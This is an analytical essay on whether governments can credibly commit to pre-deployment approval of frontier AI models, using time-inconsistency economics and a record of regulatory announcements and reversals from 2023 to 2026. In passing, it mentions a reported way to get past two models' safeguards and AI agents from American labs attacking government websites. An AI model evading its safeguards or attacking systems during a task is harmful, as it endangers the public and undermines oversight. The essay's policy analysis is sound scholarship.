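# Making pre-deployment approval of frontier AI credible against industry backlash and reversal

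## Pre-deployment approval and why a promise to enforce it may fail

Pre-deployment approval of AI is a legal requirement that developers get a public authority's consent before releasing a model. Lawmakers also call it licensing when the authority grants a licence. The proposals cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Supporters of approval worry that such a model could help people break into computer systems or make biological weapons, or that its developer could lose control of it. They also worry that a check after release would come too late.

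Some in the industry have backed the idea. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* recounts that nine days later he warned that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned rules. Several governments have wavered too, announcing a control on new models and then withdrawing or weakening it after meeting opposition. This pattern can be called the announce-retreat cycle.

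A developer that has watched this happen will take the next announcement less seriously. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that whoever made it will follow through. If developers expect the government to drop an approval rule when enforcing it becomes difficult, the rule will do little to change what they build.

### The ladder of controls

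Approval is one of several controls a government can place on a new model. These controls differ mainly in what officials may do if they dislike what they find.

The mildest control is disclosure. The developer publishes information about its model and safety practices, and the authority can penalise a failure to publish but has no power over the release. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In Congress, the July 2026 version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks by the time it is deployed, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Bills tend to mix several controls, and this one also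 includes independent audits and an emergency power, though the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* still classed it as "a visibility bill at heart".

Notification means that the developer must tell the government about a model before it exists, typically before the training run (the long computation that produces it). This gives officials time to prepare but no veto. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched how governments might go further, first by requiring a risk assessment and then by requiring official consent to the training run. Regulators already require such consent for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

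Under voluntary review, the government tests a model before release, but the developer may decline testing and the government has no formal power to block the release. The United States adopted this arrangement through an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that developers may ask officials whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose other trusted parties for early access. The order expressly disclaims any intent to create mandatory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

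Mandatory testing removes the developer's right to decline an evaluation. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made participation in a federal evaluation programme a condition of commercial use, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). But a law can require developers to take a test without requiring them to pass it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework built around a compulsory evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allowed.

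Under pre-deployment approval, a model stays off the market until the authority approves it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI approval, describes how American drug approval began. In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine for strep throat. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the bottles. A 1938 law then required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but the FDA had only 60 days to refuse one and could not check whether it worked. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness.

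*Certified Safe* would apply a similar procedure to AI, modelled mostly on the certification of aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before training a model that used more than some threshold of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer could release the model only if the results met the requirements.

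Two proposals from December 2026 differ in what happens when an official does not act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would set safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. Inaction would therefore hold up a release under the MONITOR Act but allow it under the SAFE AI Act. This difference is important if we expect officials to come under pressure.

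The last power is recall, which means having a model withdrawn after release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two released models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that users had got past the models' safeguards. Anthropic had to take both offline entirely for more than two weeks, according to ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Recall can work when the developer runs the model on its own servers, but not once the developer has published it for anyone to download, because there is no way to collect the copies.

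A country's place on this ladder may differ between law and practice. Developers who fear other penalties may wait for government consent that no law requires, which is known as de facto licensing. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the American review was truly voluntary as an open question. Hashim and colleagues went further, writing that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

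### The flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes one reason governments fail to do what they announce, even when they are neither weak nor acting in bad faith. Its best-known example is a flood plain where, all things considered, it would be better if nobody built houses. Dams and levees are costly, so the government's best policy is to announce that it will not build any. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere, and the government would never have to leave anyone unprotected.

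But suppose people build anyway. Once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government builds the levees. People foresaw this, which is why they built. The country ends up with houses in the wrong place and a bill for flood defences, although everyone acted sensibly at each step.

Economists call this time inconsistency. The policy that is best to announce is no longer the one the government prefers when it is time to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. The government in the story has the same aims throughout and understands the consequences of what it does. Kydland and Prescott ruled out short-sightedness as the cause. The threat was useful because it could influence where people built. Once they have built, it no longer can, so a government deciding afresh ignores that benefit. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland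 and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which explains their Nobel Prize, stresses that the problem arises even when government and citizens want the same things.

Time inconsistency is narrower than the everyday idea of a broken promise. A government that drops a rule because it has learned the rule was mistaken is not being time-inconsistent, and neither is a new government that drops it because it has different aims. Lobbying is a separate cause of reversal, though it often works alongside time inconsistency, since the people who built the houses now have a strong reason to campaign for levees.

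### A finished model

The same reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. If a government announces that it will refuse any frontier model that fails a set of safety tests, a developer must decide early how much to spend on passing them and whether to delay or redesign a model that might fall short. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over a hundred million dollars in 2024, and Belfield expected it to reach billions and then tens of billions if trends continued.

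Two years later, the developer has spent billions on a finished model, and it fails one of the tests. Refusing approval won't recover the money or make the developer more careful with a model that already exists. It will cause visible losses for investors and customers, while the harm from release is uncertain. Ministers will also hear that foreign rivals are about to release something similar. Officials who judge the case on its merits at that point may well prefer to approve the model with a few conditions. The developer expected this from the start, so it spent less on safety than the announced rule called for.

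One large developer can create a fait accompli alone, whereas a householder on the flood plain needs neighbours to build too. In other ways, the comparison overstates how hard it is for the government to keep its promise. If a test shows a clear and grave danger, refusal is still the best choice after the money is spent, so the government has no reason to break its promise. The problem arises with models whose risks are uncertain or moderate. The government also deals with the same few companies repeatedly. A refusal that looks wasteful today can influence what they build next, which gives a government that cares about its reputation a reason to stand firm that is absent from the one-off flood-plain case.

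Timing also matters. Kydland and Prescott observed that the houses go up "in the absence of a law prohibiting" them, and a building ban takes effect before construction starts. Requiring approval for a training run has the same advantage over requiring it for a release, because officials decide before the developer has spent most of the money. But they also decide before anyone can test the model, so early approval cannot fully replace a decision before release.

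### Independent central banks, and rules versus discretion

Governments have met this problem most often with inflation. A government that promises stable prices can gain a brief rise in employment by letting prices climb faster than people expected, and the temptation is strongest before an election. People learn to expect this, so wages and prices rise in advance and the country gets the inflation without the jobs. Before 1989, New Zealand's politicians would call on the central bank to fight inflation and then overrule it when it tried (Conversable Economist, *New Zealand the Birthplace of Inflation Targeting*, 2025). One remedy is to delegate the decision to a body whose members the government cannot easily direct or dismiss. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 for handing control of interest rates to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.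 New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom all reformed their central banks with this research in mind. Elected politicians normally keep control of the goal, such as an inflation target, and the bank chooses how to reach it. Debelle defended this division in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, after twenty years of experience with it. How well such independence survives political pressure is contested.

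The other remedy is to restrict the choice itself. The debate over whether to do so is known as rules versus discretion. A rule makes policymakers follow a plan fixed in advance, while discretion lets them choose whatever seems best in each case. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, contrast a flat ban on flood relief with a rule that pays every victim 10 percent of the value of the damaged property. Both bind the government, but the second allows some relief. Any rule may fit badly when something unexpected happens, such as a flood on a river that almost never floods, where the victims took no foolish risk. Buol and Vaughan add that discretion can be credible too, if the officials are insulated from politics or have a record of doing what they said. For AI, a strict rule might forbid releasing any model that fails a listed test, while a discretionary regime would let officials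 weigh the failure against the model's benefits. Since both the models and the tests change quickly, the case for flexibility is stronger than it is for flood relief, but there is also more opportunity to use flexibility as an excuse.

### How a regime can fail

Repeal is the most visible failure. When a legislature repeals the law or a president revokes the order the regime depends on, everyone can see who did it.

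Postponement leaves the law in place but delays when it starts to apply. It is easier to defend, since ministers can say that they still support the policy and only want time to get the details right. Any long gap between passage and application gives developers time to ask for a delay. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, for instance, would take effect only after 18 months.

Non-enforcement is harder to detect because the requirement remains law while the authority never refuses anyone, grants every exemption, or lacks the staff to examine what it receives. Buol and Vaughan give the example of bank supervisors who announce that they will close any bank whose capital falls below 5 percent of its assets, then keep such a bank open to avoid the cost of closing it. Other bankers notice and let their own capital run down. A law may also go unenforced because officials have not finished writing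 its terms. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed to a 2022 statute on reporting cyberattacks that, four years after passage, still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

A government can also break a promise *not* to impose approval. Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. Once an invention exists, the public gains if the government withdraws the patent and lets everyone copy it, but inventors who expect this will invent less. AI developers likewise invest on the understanding that they will be free to sell what they build. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House had said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, which it called government overreach. Yet the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic came in the same month as the executive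 order that disclaimed licensing. The Commerce order may have been an honest response to new evidence about what the models could do, in which case it was not time inconsistency in the strict sense, but the effect on developers is much the same. A company that trusts neither a promise to regulate nor a promise to refrain has reason to seek informal consent before every release, which is how de facto licensing takes hold.

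There are four positions on what to do. Some would bind the government in advance with a statute and an independent regulator, which would make backing down slow and difficult. Others would leave the decision with the executive, which can adapt as models and threats change. A third group would give the testing to a standards body that the industry funds and the government supervises. A fourth would not mandate approval yet, because they think the tests are too immature, or the burden on smaller competitors too heavy, to justify a power to refuse approval.

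## Approval plans announced and withdrawn, 2023 to 2026

Governments have been announcing and abandoning controls on frontier models since 2023, and these positions can be checked against that record. Few of the plans involved approval in the strict sense. Most relied on reporting duties, safety plans or voluntary review, which are weaker controls. The plans are still evidence of whether governments keep a control when it meets opposition.

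### Biden's reporting order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, relying on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how it protected the model against theft, and the results of its safety tests. The order also called for cloud-computing companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. These measures gave officials information but no power over a model's release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes them as the order's main regulations on companies, and as small compared with what the Trump administration has assembled since.

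The strongest opposition came from Republicans, who promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation. Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, with a single signature on a document that also revoked dozens of other Biden-era orders. The order had lasted just under fifteen months, and the Commerce Department had not finished the rule it proposed in September 2024 to make the reporting regular.

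### India's advisory

In an advisory to internet platforms on March 1, 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told companies to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users an AI model that was still under testing or otherwise unreliable. The advisory followed a row over Google's Gemini chatbot, which had given an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that a minister said broke Indian law.

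As worded, the advisory required approval before deployment, but the ministry did not explain how to apply, what tests a model had to pass or how soon officials would answer. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the deputy minister responsible, conceded that the advisory was not legally binding, though he described it as a signal of future regulation.

Indian start-up founders attacked the advisory within days, as did American investors and executives, including Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity. On March 4 Chandrasekhar said the advisory was aimed at large platforms and that start-ups would not need permission. On March 15, two weeks after issuing the advisory, the ministry replaced it with one that dropped the permission requirement and instead asked companies to label unreliable models.

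### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, but developers would have judged that risk themselves and needed no official's consent to release. If the state disagreed, it could have sued afterwards.

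OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. In August Wiener accepted amendments that removed a planned state agency for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for similar changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins at the end of August.

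Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued in his veto message that a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security. The industry's main complaint, by contrast, was that the bill required too much of developers. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill also written by Senator Scott Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices.

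### The promised British bill

The United Kingdom government promised a law on frontier AI but never produced a text that could be amended or repealed. In July 2024 the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned laws, said that Keir Starmer's new Labour government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill would come within a year and turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. The Guardian reported in 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill twice, first to stay in step with the Trump administration and then to write a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

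The King's Speech of May 13, 2026 listed 37 bills. None would regulate AI further, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). One would instead temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could test innovative AI products.

By October Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister, and pressure for a law had grown after AI agents from American laboratories attacked government websites in several countries. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and because copyright law made the training illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), a technology lawyer said Narayan was overstating the law, because the risk of being sued for training on unlicensed material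 does not amount to a ban.

On October 12 Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not say what would make legislation necessary. Under the measures announced that day, ministers would consider adding rules on reporting AI incidents and near misses to an existing cybersecurity bill. The only step on releases was Narayan's request, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that developers not release a system whose risks they cannot adequately control.

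In the most recent statement, on December 6, 2026, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that the law should not require testing before release, because Britain might then lose access to frontier models. He added that no country could pass such a law alone. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, notes that the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for testing before release to become the norm. Officials also feared that a new regulator could end the early access to American models that the country's AI Security Institute now gets by agreement.

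Reynolds's argument was about credibility as well as cost. A duty to test has force only if Britain would keep an untested model out, and British businesses would bear much of the loss if it did. A developer that doubted Britain's resolve could withhold its model and wait for ministers to give way, much as Altman hinted he might do to the European Union in 2023. It is unclear how likely this is. Constantin mentions no developer that has threatened to leave Britain, and the Labour MP Liam Byrne maintains that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold there.

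### Washington, May 2026

The American reversals of 2026 were faster, and they began under an administration that had taken office promising to leave AI alone. In April Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. By early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to have early access but no power to block releases, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

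On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, went further, telling Fox Business that officials were studying an order under which future models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg, in a dispatch reprinted by Claims Journal as *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), reported the remark but said it was unclear whether testing would be mandatory. Hassett had also hedged with the word "possibly", and his remark was a sign of what some officials wanted rather than a decision. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

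The draft order that emerged was much milder. Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, already contained a clause stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated support.

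The White House invited company leaders to a signing on Thursday, May 21, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump said he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, who had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in March but still had influence, had called him that morning. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which both build advanced models, also spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*.

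These accounts rest mainly on unnamed sources, and they differ on how much the calls mattered. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "hates regulation". According to Gizmodo, Politico also reported that the White House was unhappy that some chief executives were sending deputies to the ceremony. But most reports agree that Sacks's intervention was important. Earlier that week, Sacks had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the plan. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he then argued to Trump that voluntary vetting would work as de facto licensing and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

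The complaint about delay had some merit. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), two legal scholars who favoured the order, accepted that a 90-day wait was a real drawback in a fast race, and noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. They also warned that if the order were cancelled, officials would keep getting access through back channels, with no settled terms. They expected officials to improvise under pressure when a serious threat appeared, and to overreach. They published this on May 26, seventeen days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic.

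### The order of June 2

Trump signed a revised order in private on June 2, twelve days after cancelling the ceremony. The revision cut the review period from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14. The other notable change added the Commerce Secretary to the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had won the delay but lost the larger fight, since the two texts were nearly the same. BGR is a lobbying firm, but a comparison of the texts supports his conclusion.

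The Associated Press's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) describes vetting for up to a month before public release. But in the text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners". A developer that shares a model with partners first and the public later could therefore face a longer wait overall.

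Sacks praised the signed order for expressly forbidding a new licensing regime, though the same clause had appeared word for word in the May draft. It reads, in part, "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory requirement for licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. A White House official later described the order as barring any such requirement, but the clause only prevents anyone from using that section of the order as a basis for licensing. The order's closing provisions preserve every authority that departments already have by law and give no one a right to enforce the order in court. The clause therefore gave developers no legal protection against a department that relied on powers from other laws.

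### Export controls on Anthropic

The Commerce Department did so ten days later. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter that required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had released Fable 5, the version of Mythos with stronger safeguards for general use, three days earlier.

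Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to act when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm considered both uses novel. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

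The administration's stated reason was national security, specifically that hostile actors might bypass the safeguards that prevent misuse. According to press reports, the concern came from another American company, which had told senior officials that researchers had found a way to do this. Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found minor flaws that other public models could also find. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government never published the evidence an outsider would need to check. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export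 Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not disclosed the order either.

In its statement, Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, provided that the power comes from a statute and is used through a transparent process based on technical facts.

On June 26 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted a group of trusted partners from the controls, which let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30 he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, which referred to a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by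 then promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating safeguard failures. The department published nothing that shows whether the risk had fallen, the first assessment had been too severe, or the government had wanted cooperation and got it.

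### GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

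OpenAI agreed, though Altman told employees that this was not how the company preferred to release models in the long term. The limited preview began on June 26. OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request and had shared the participants' names with officials. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported a stricter arrangement, in which the government had to clear customers before they could use the model.

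The testing centre CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Reuters could not immediately verify this. In *Scoop* (2026), a White House official rejected the description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, after what the company also called a green light from the government.

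Both accounts can be true under de facto licensing, with OpenAI waiting for permission it did not legally need. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the treatment of Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. The libertarian Adam Thierer had said much the same in mid-June, when he called the vetting "not voluntary at all" in a comment republished as R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). But fear of the same treatment cannot be the whole explanation, because Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic switched off its models.

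By then, the government had reversed itself in both directions within about two months. An adviser spoke of drug-style approval, but in May the president refused to sign even a voluntary plan. He then signed a slightly weaker one that disclaimed licensing. Ten days later, in June, his Commerce Secretary imposed a licence requirement, then removed it before the end of the month. Developers who relied on either the promise of oversight or the promise of freedom would have been wrong. The order the president signed had given agencies 60 days to design a regular process, so the Commerce Department had none to follow when it acted. Officials finished that framework in early August and did not publish it.

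### Broken promises and corrections

To tell a broken promise from a reasonable correction, it helps to ask whether new evidence on risk or cost arrived between the announcement and the reversal, and whether the government had said beforehand what would make it change course.

If there was new evidence and the government had stated in advance that such evidence would change its plan, the change was part of the original policy and should do little harm to credibility. If there was new evidence but no stated condition, the government may have acted honestly, but developers cannot tell whether it would have found some other reason to retreat. If there was neither, they have good grounds to conclude that pressure works. An objection counts as new evidence only if it contains something officials did not know when they announced the plan. This test is hard to apply because lobbyists often know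 things about cost that officials don't.

The test also assumes that a government is reversing its own promise. Biden's order fails both questions, but Trump had campaigned on repealing it and never shared its aims. Newsom had not promised to sign SB 1047, so his veto broke no commitment, but developers learned from it that a bill with large majorities can still be vetoed.

| Case | New evidence on risk or cost? | Conditions stated beforehand? | Judgement |
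|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, rescinded January 2025 | None that explains the repeal | No | New government with different aims |
| India's permission requirement, dropped March 2024 | Complaints about start-ups' costs, which officials could have foreseen | No | Broken promise, probably after careless drafting |
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | None cited in the veto message | No | No promise by the governor to break |
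| UK frontier AI bill, still absent December 2026 | More evidence of risk; possible loss of access to US models | No | Probably a broken promise; evidence on access is thin |
| US draft order, signing cancelled May 21, 2026 | None made public | No | Broken promise, largely repaired on June 2 |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 12, 2026 | A reported way round safeguards, of disputed seriousness | No | Too thin to judge |
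| Export controls withdrawn, June 30, 2026 | An unpublished evaluation | No | Too thin to judge |
| GPT-5.6 restricted in June 2026 and cleared in July | Unpublished test results | No | Too thin to judge |

The American cases from June onwards are the hardest to judge because the deciding evidence is secret. Officials may have had new information about a dangerous capability, which is the kind of evidence a government should act on. But there are also signs of uneven treatment. In May Kahn noted that both OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute considered OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos, yet the US government had not examined GPT-5.5's wider release as closely. A difference in safeguards might justify that, but nobody outside the government can check.

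The Commerce Department could have kept a particular flaw secret and still announced in advance how serious a failure of safeguards would lead it to suspend a model, and what a developer would have to show to get the suspension lifted. Such a rule could use the common scale that Anthropic proposed at the end of June. None of the governments in the table had stated such a condition before changing course.

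## The case for binding the government in advance

Every government in that record was free to change course when its plan became inconvenient. One school of thought treats this freedom as the main defect and holds that approval works only if the government binds itself before developers decide how much to spend on safety. A model that fails its tests should then probably stay off the market even when ministers would prefer to let it through. The argument comes from monetary economists, who have worked out in some detail when people will believe a promise and what its maker must give up to be believed.

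### What reputation can do alone

Perhaps a government doesn't need to tie its hands, and can earn belief simply by keeping its word. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, examined this possibility. In their model, the public forms an expectation of inflation and the policymaker then chooses the actual rate. Each period, society bears a cost:

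cost = (a/2) × inflation² − b × (inflation − expected inflation)

The first part is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of unexpected inflation, which can raise employment and reduce the real value of the government's debts. The constants a and b set the weight of each part.

If a = 1 and b = 6, values chosen only for easy arithmetic, a policymaker who takes expectations as given does best by setting inflation at b/a, or 6 percent. The public can work this out and expects 6 percent, so the inflation surprises no one and brings no benefit, and society's loss is 18. If a law fixed inflation at zero and everyone believed it, the loss would be 0. But once people expect zero, the policymaker can choose 6 percent and reduce the loss to −18, a net gain. Barro and Gordon call this gain the temptation.

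Only the loss of trust deters the policymaker from breaking a promise. In the model, the public responds to a broken promise by expecting 6 percent inflation in the next period, and then trusts the government again. Cheating therefore leads to a loss of 18 one period later. A policymaker who weights next period's losses at a fraction q of today's faces a penalty of 18q, which is always smaller than the temptation of 18, so a promise of zero inflation isn't credible. The lowest inflation rate the policymaker can credibly promise is (b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q), which is 2 percent if q is 0.5 and about 0.3 percent if q is 0.9.

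Reputation therefore achieves most of what a binding rule would for a patient government, but only part of it for an impatient one. A minister who expects to leave office within a year gives little weight to the future and so has a low q. Frequent applications from the same few companies would raise it. The outcome also depends heavily on how long distrust lasts. Longer distrust would support stricter promises, but Barro and Gordon had no satisfactory way to determine how long it would last.

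They also considered a case in which the benefit of surprise inflation varies, high in a war and low in quiet times. The best policy is then to be stricter in quiet times than seems sensible, even if this causes a recession, and to draw on the resulting trust in an emergency. An AI regulator following this advice would refuse a weak application when little was at stake, so that developers would not read a wartime exception as a general retreat.

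A commitment made in advance works only if people can see whether the government kept it. *“Rules vs. Discretion” after Twenty-five Years* makes ease of observation one criterion for choosing a policy, because reputations break down less often when the public can monitor the policy closely. The American decisions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 would do badly by this criterion, since officials published neither a standard nor the test results.

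### A stricter regulator

Delegation may supply the firmness that reputation lacks. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who is more averse to inflation than society is. In Barro and Gordon's model, for example, a banker who acts as if a were 3 will choose 2 percent inflation, where society's own preferences would have led to 6 percent. The public expects 2 percent, and the loss to society falls from 18 to 2 without any help from reputation.

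However, such a banker reacts too little to unexpected events. If a war made surprise inflation far more valuable, a banker who cared only about prices would refuse to create it. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker places a large but finite weight on inflation. The equivalent for AI is a regulator who takes harm more seriously than ministers do but still approves models that are safe enough.

Rogoff's *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a paper from the following year, examines how a legislature could arrange this. A constitutional amendment would bind the government most tightly, but its drafters can't foresee every kind of shock, and if they add a vague exception to cover the rest, governments may abuse it. An independent central bank binds the government less tightly because the legislature can revoke the bank's charter. Rogoff argued that the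 charter still helps as long as revoking it takes time. Congress may sincerely complain that the central banker keeps interest rates too high, yet reappoint the same person because it wants people to expect low inflation next year.

For AI, this sets a fairly modest requirement. A law can influence how much safety work a developer decides to do if repealing it would take longer than the time between that decision and the request for approval, even if the law doesn't last the decade. Rogoff also suggested long terms of office, and noted a proposal for overlapping ones, because officials who expect to still be in office when the consequences arrive have a higher q.

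He took seriously the objection that an independent central bank is a "mere veil", which the government will override whenever the bank seriously obstructs it. He replied that legislatures are slow because their members disagree. Surprise inflation helps debtors at the expense of creditors, so somebody always has a reason to stall using procedural rules. This reply applies to AI only if someone with influence in the legislature would lose from a reversal. People whom approval might protect from an uncertain future harm are harder to organise than creditors.

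*Monetary Policy without Commitment*, a more recent model by Afrouzi, Halac, Rogoff and colleagues, finds a large welfare loss when a central bank cannot commit, compared with one that targets inflation. This supports the theory's importance for monetary policy, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be for AI, where the harms are much harder to measure.

### An override at a price

The economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a way to soften the trade-off in 1992. In her model, the government appoints a strict central banker and keeps the power to overrule or dismiss that person, but suffers a loss if it uses that power. In ordinary times the loss is larger than anything the government would gain, so the banker acts freely. In an extreme crisis the gain would outweigh the loss, so the banker gives way just far enough to keep the government from stepping in. If the government can choose both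 the banker's strictness and the size of the loss, it does better than with a strict banker it could never overrule.

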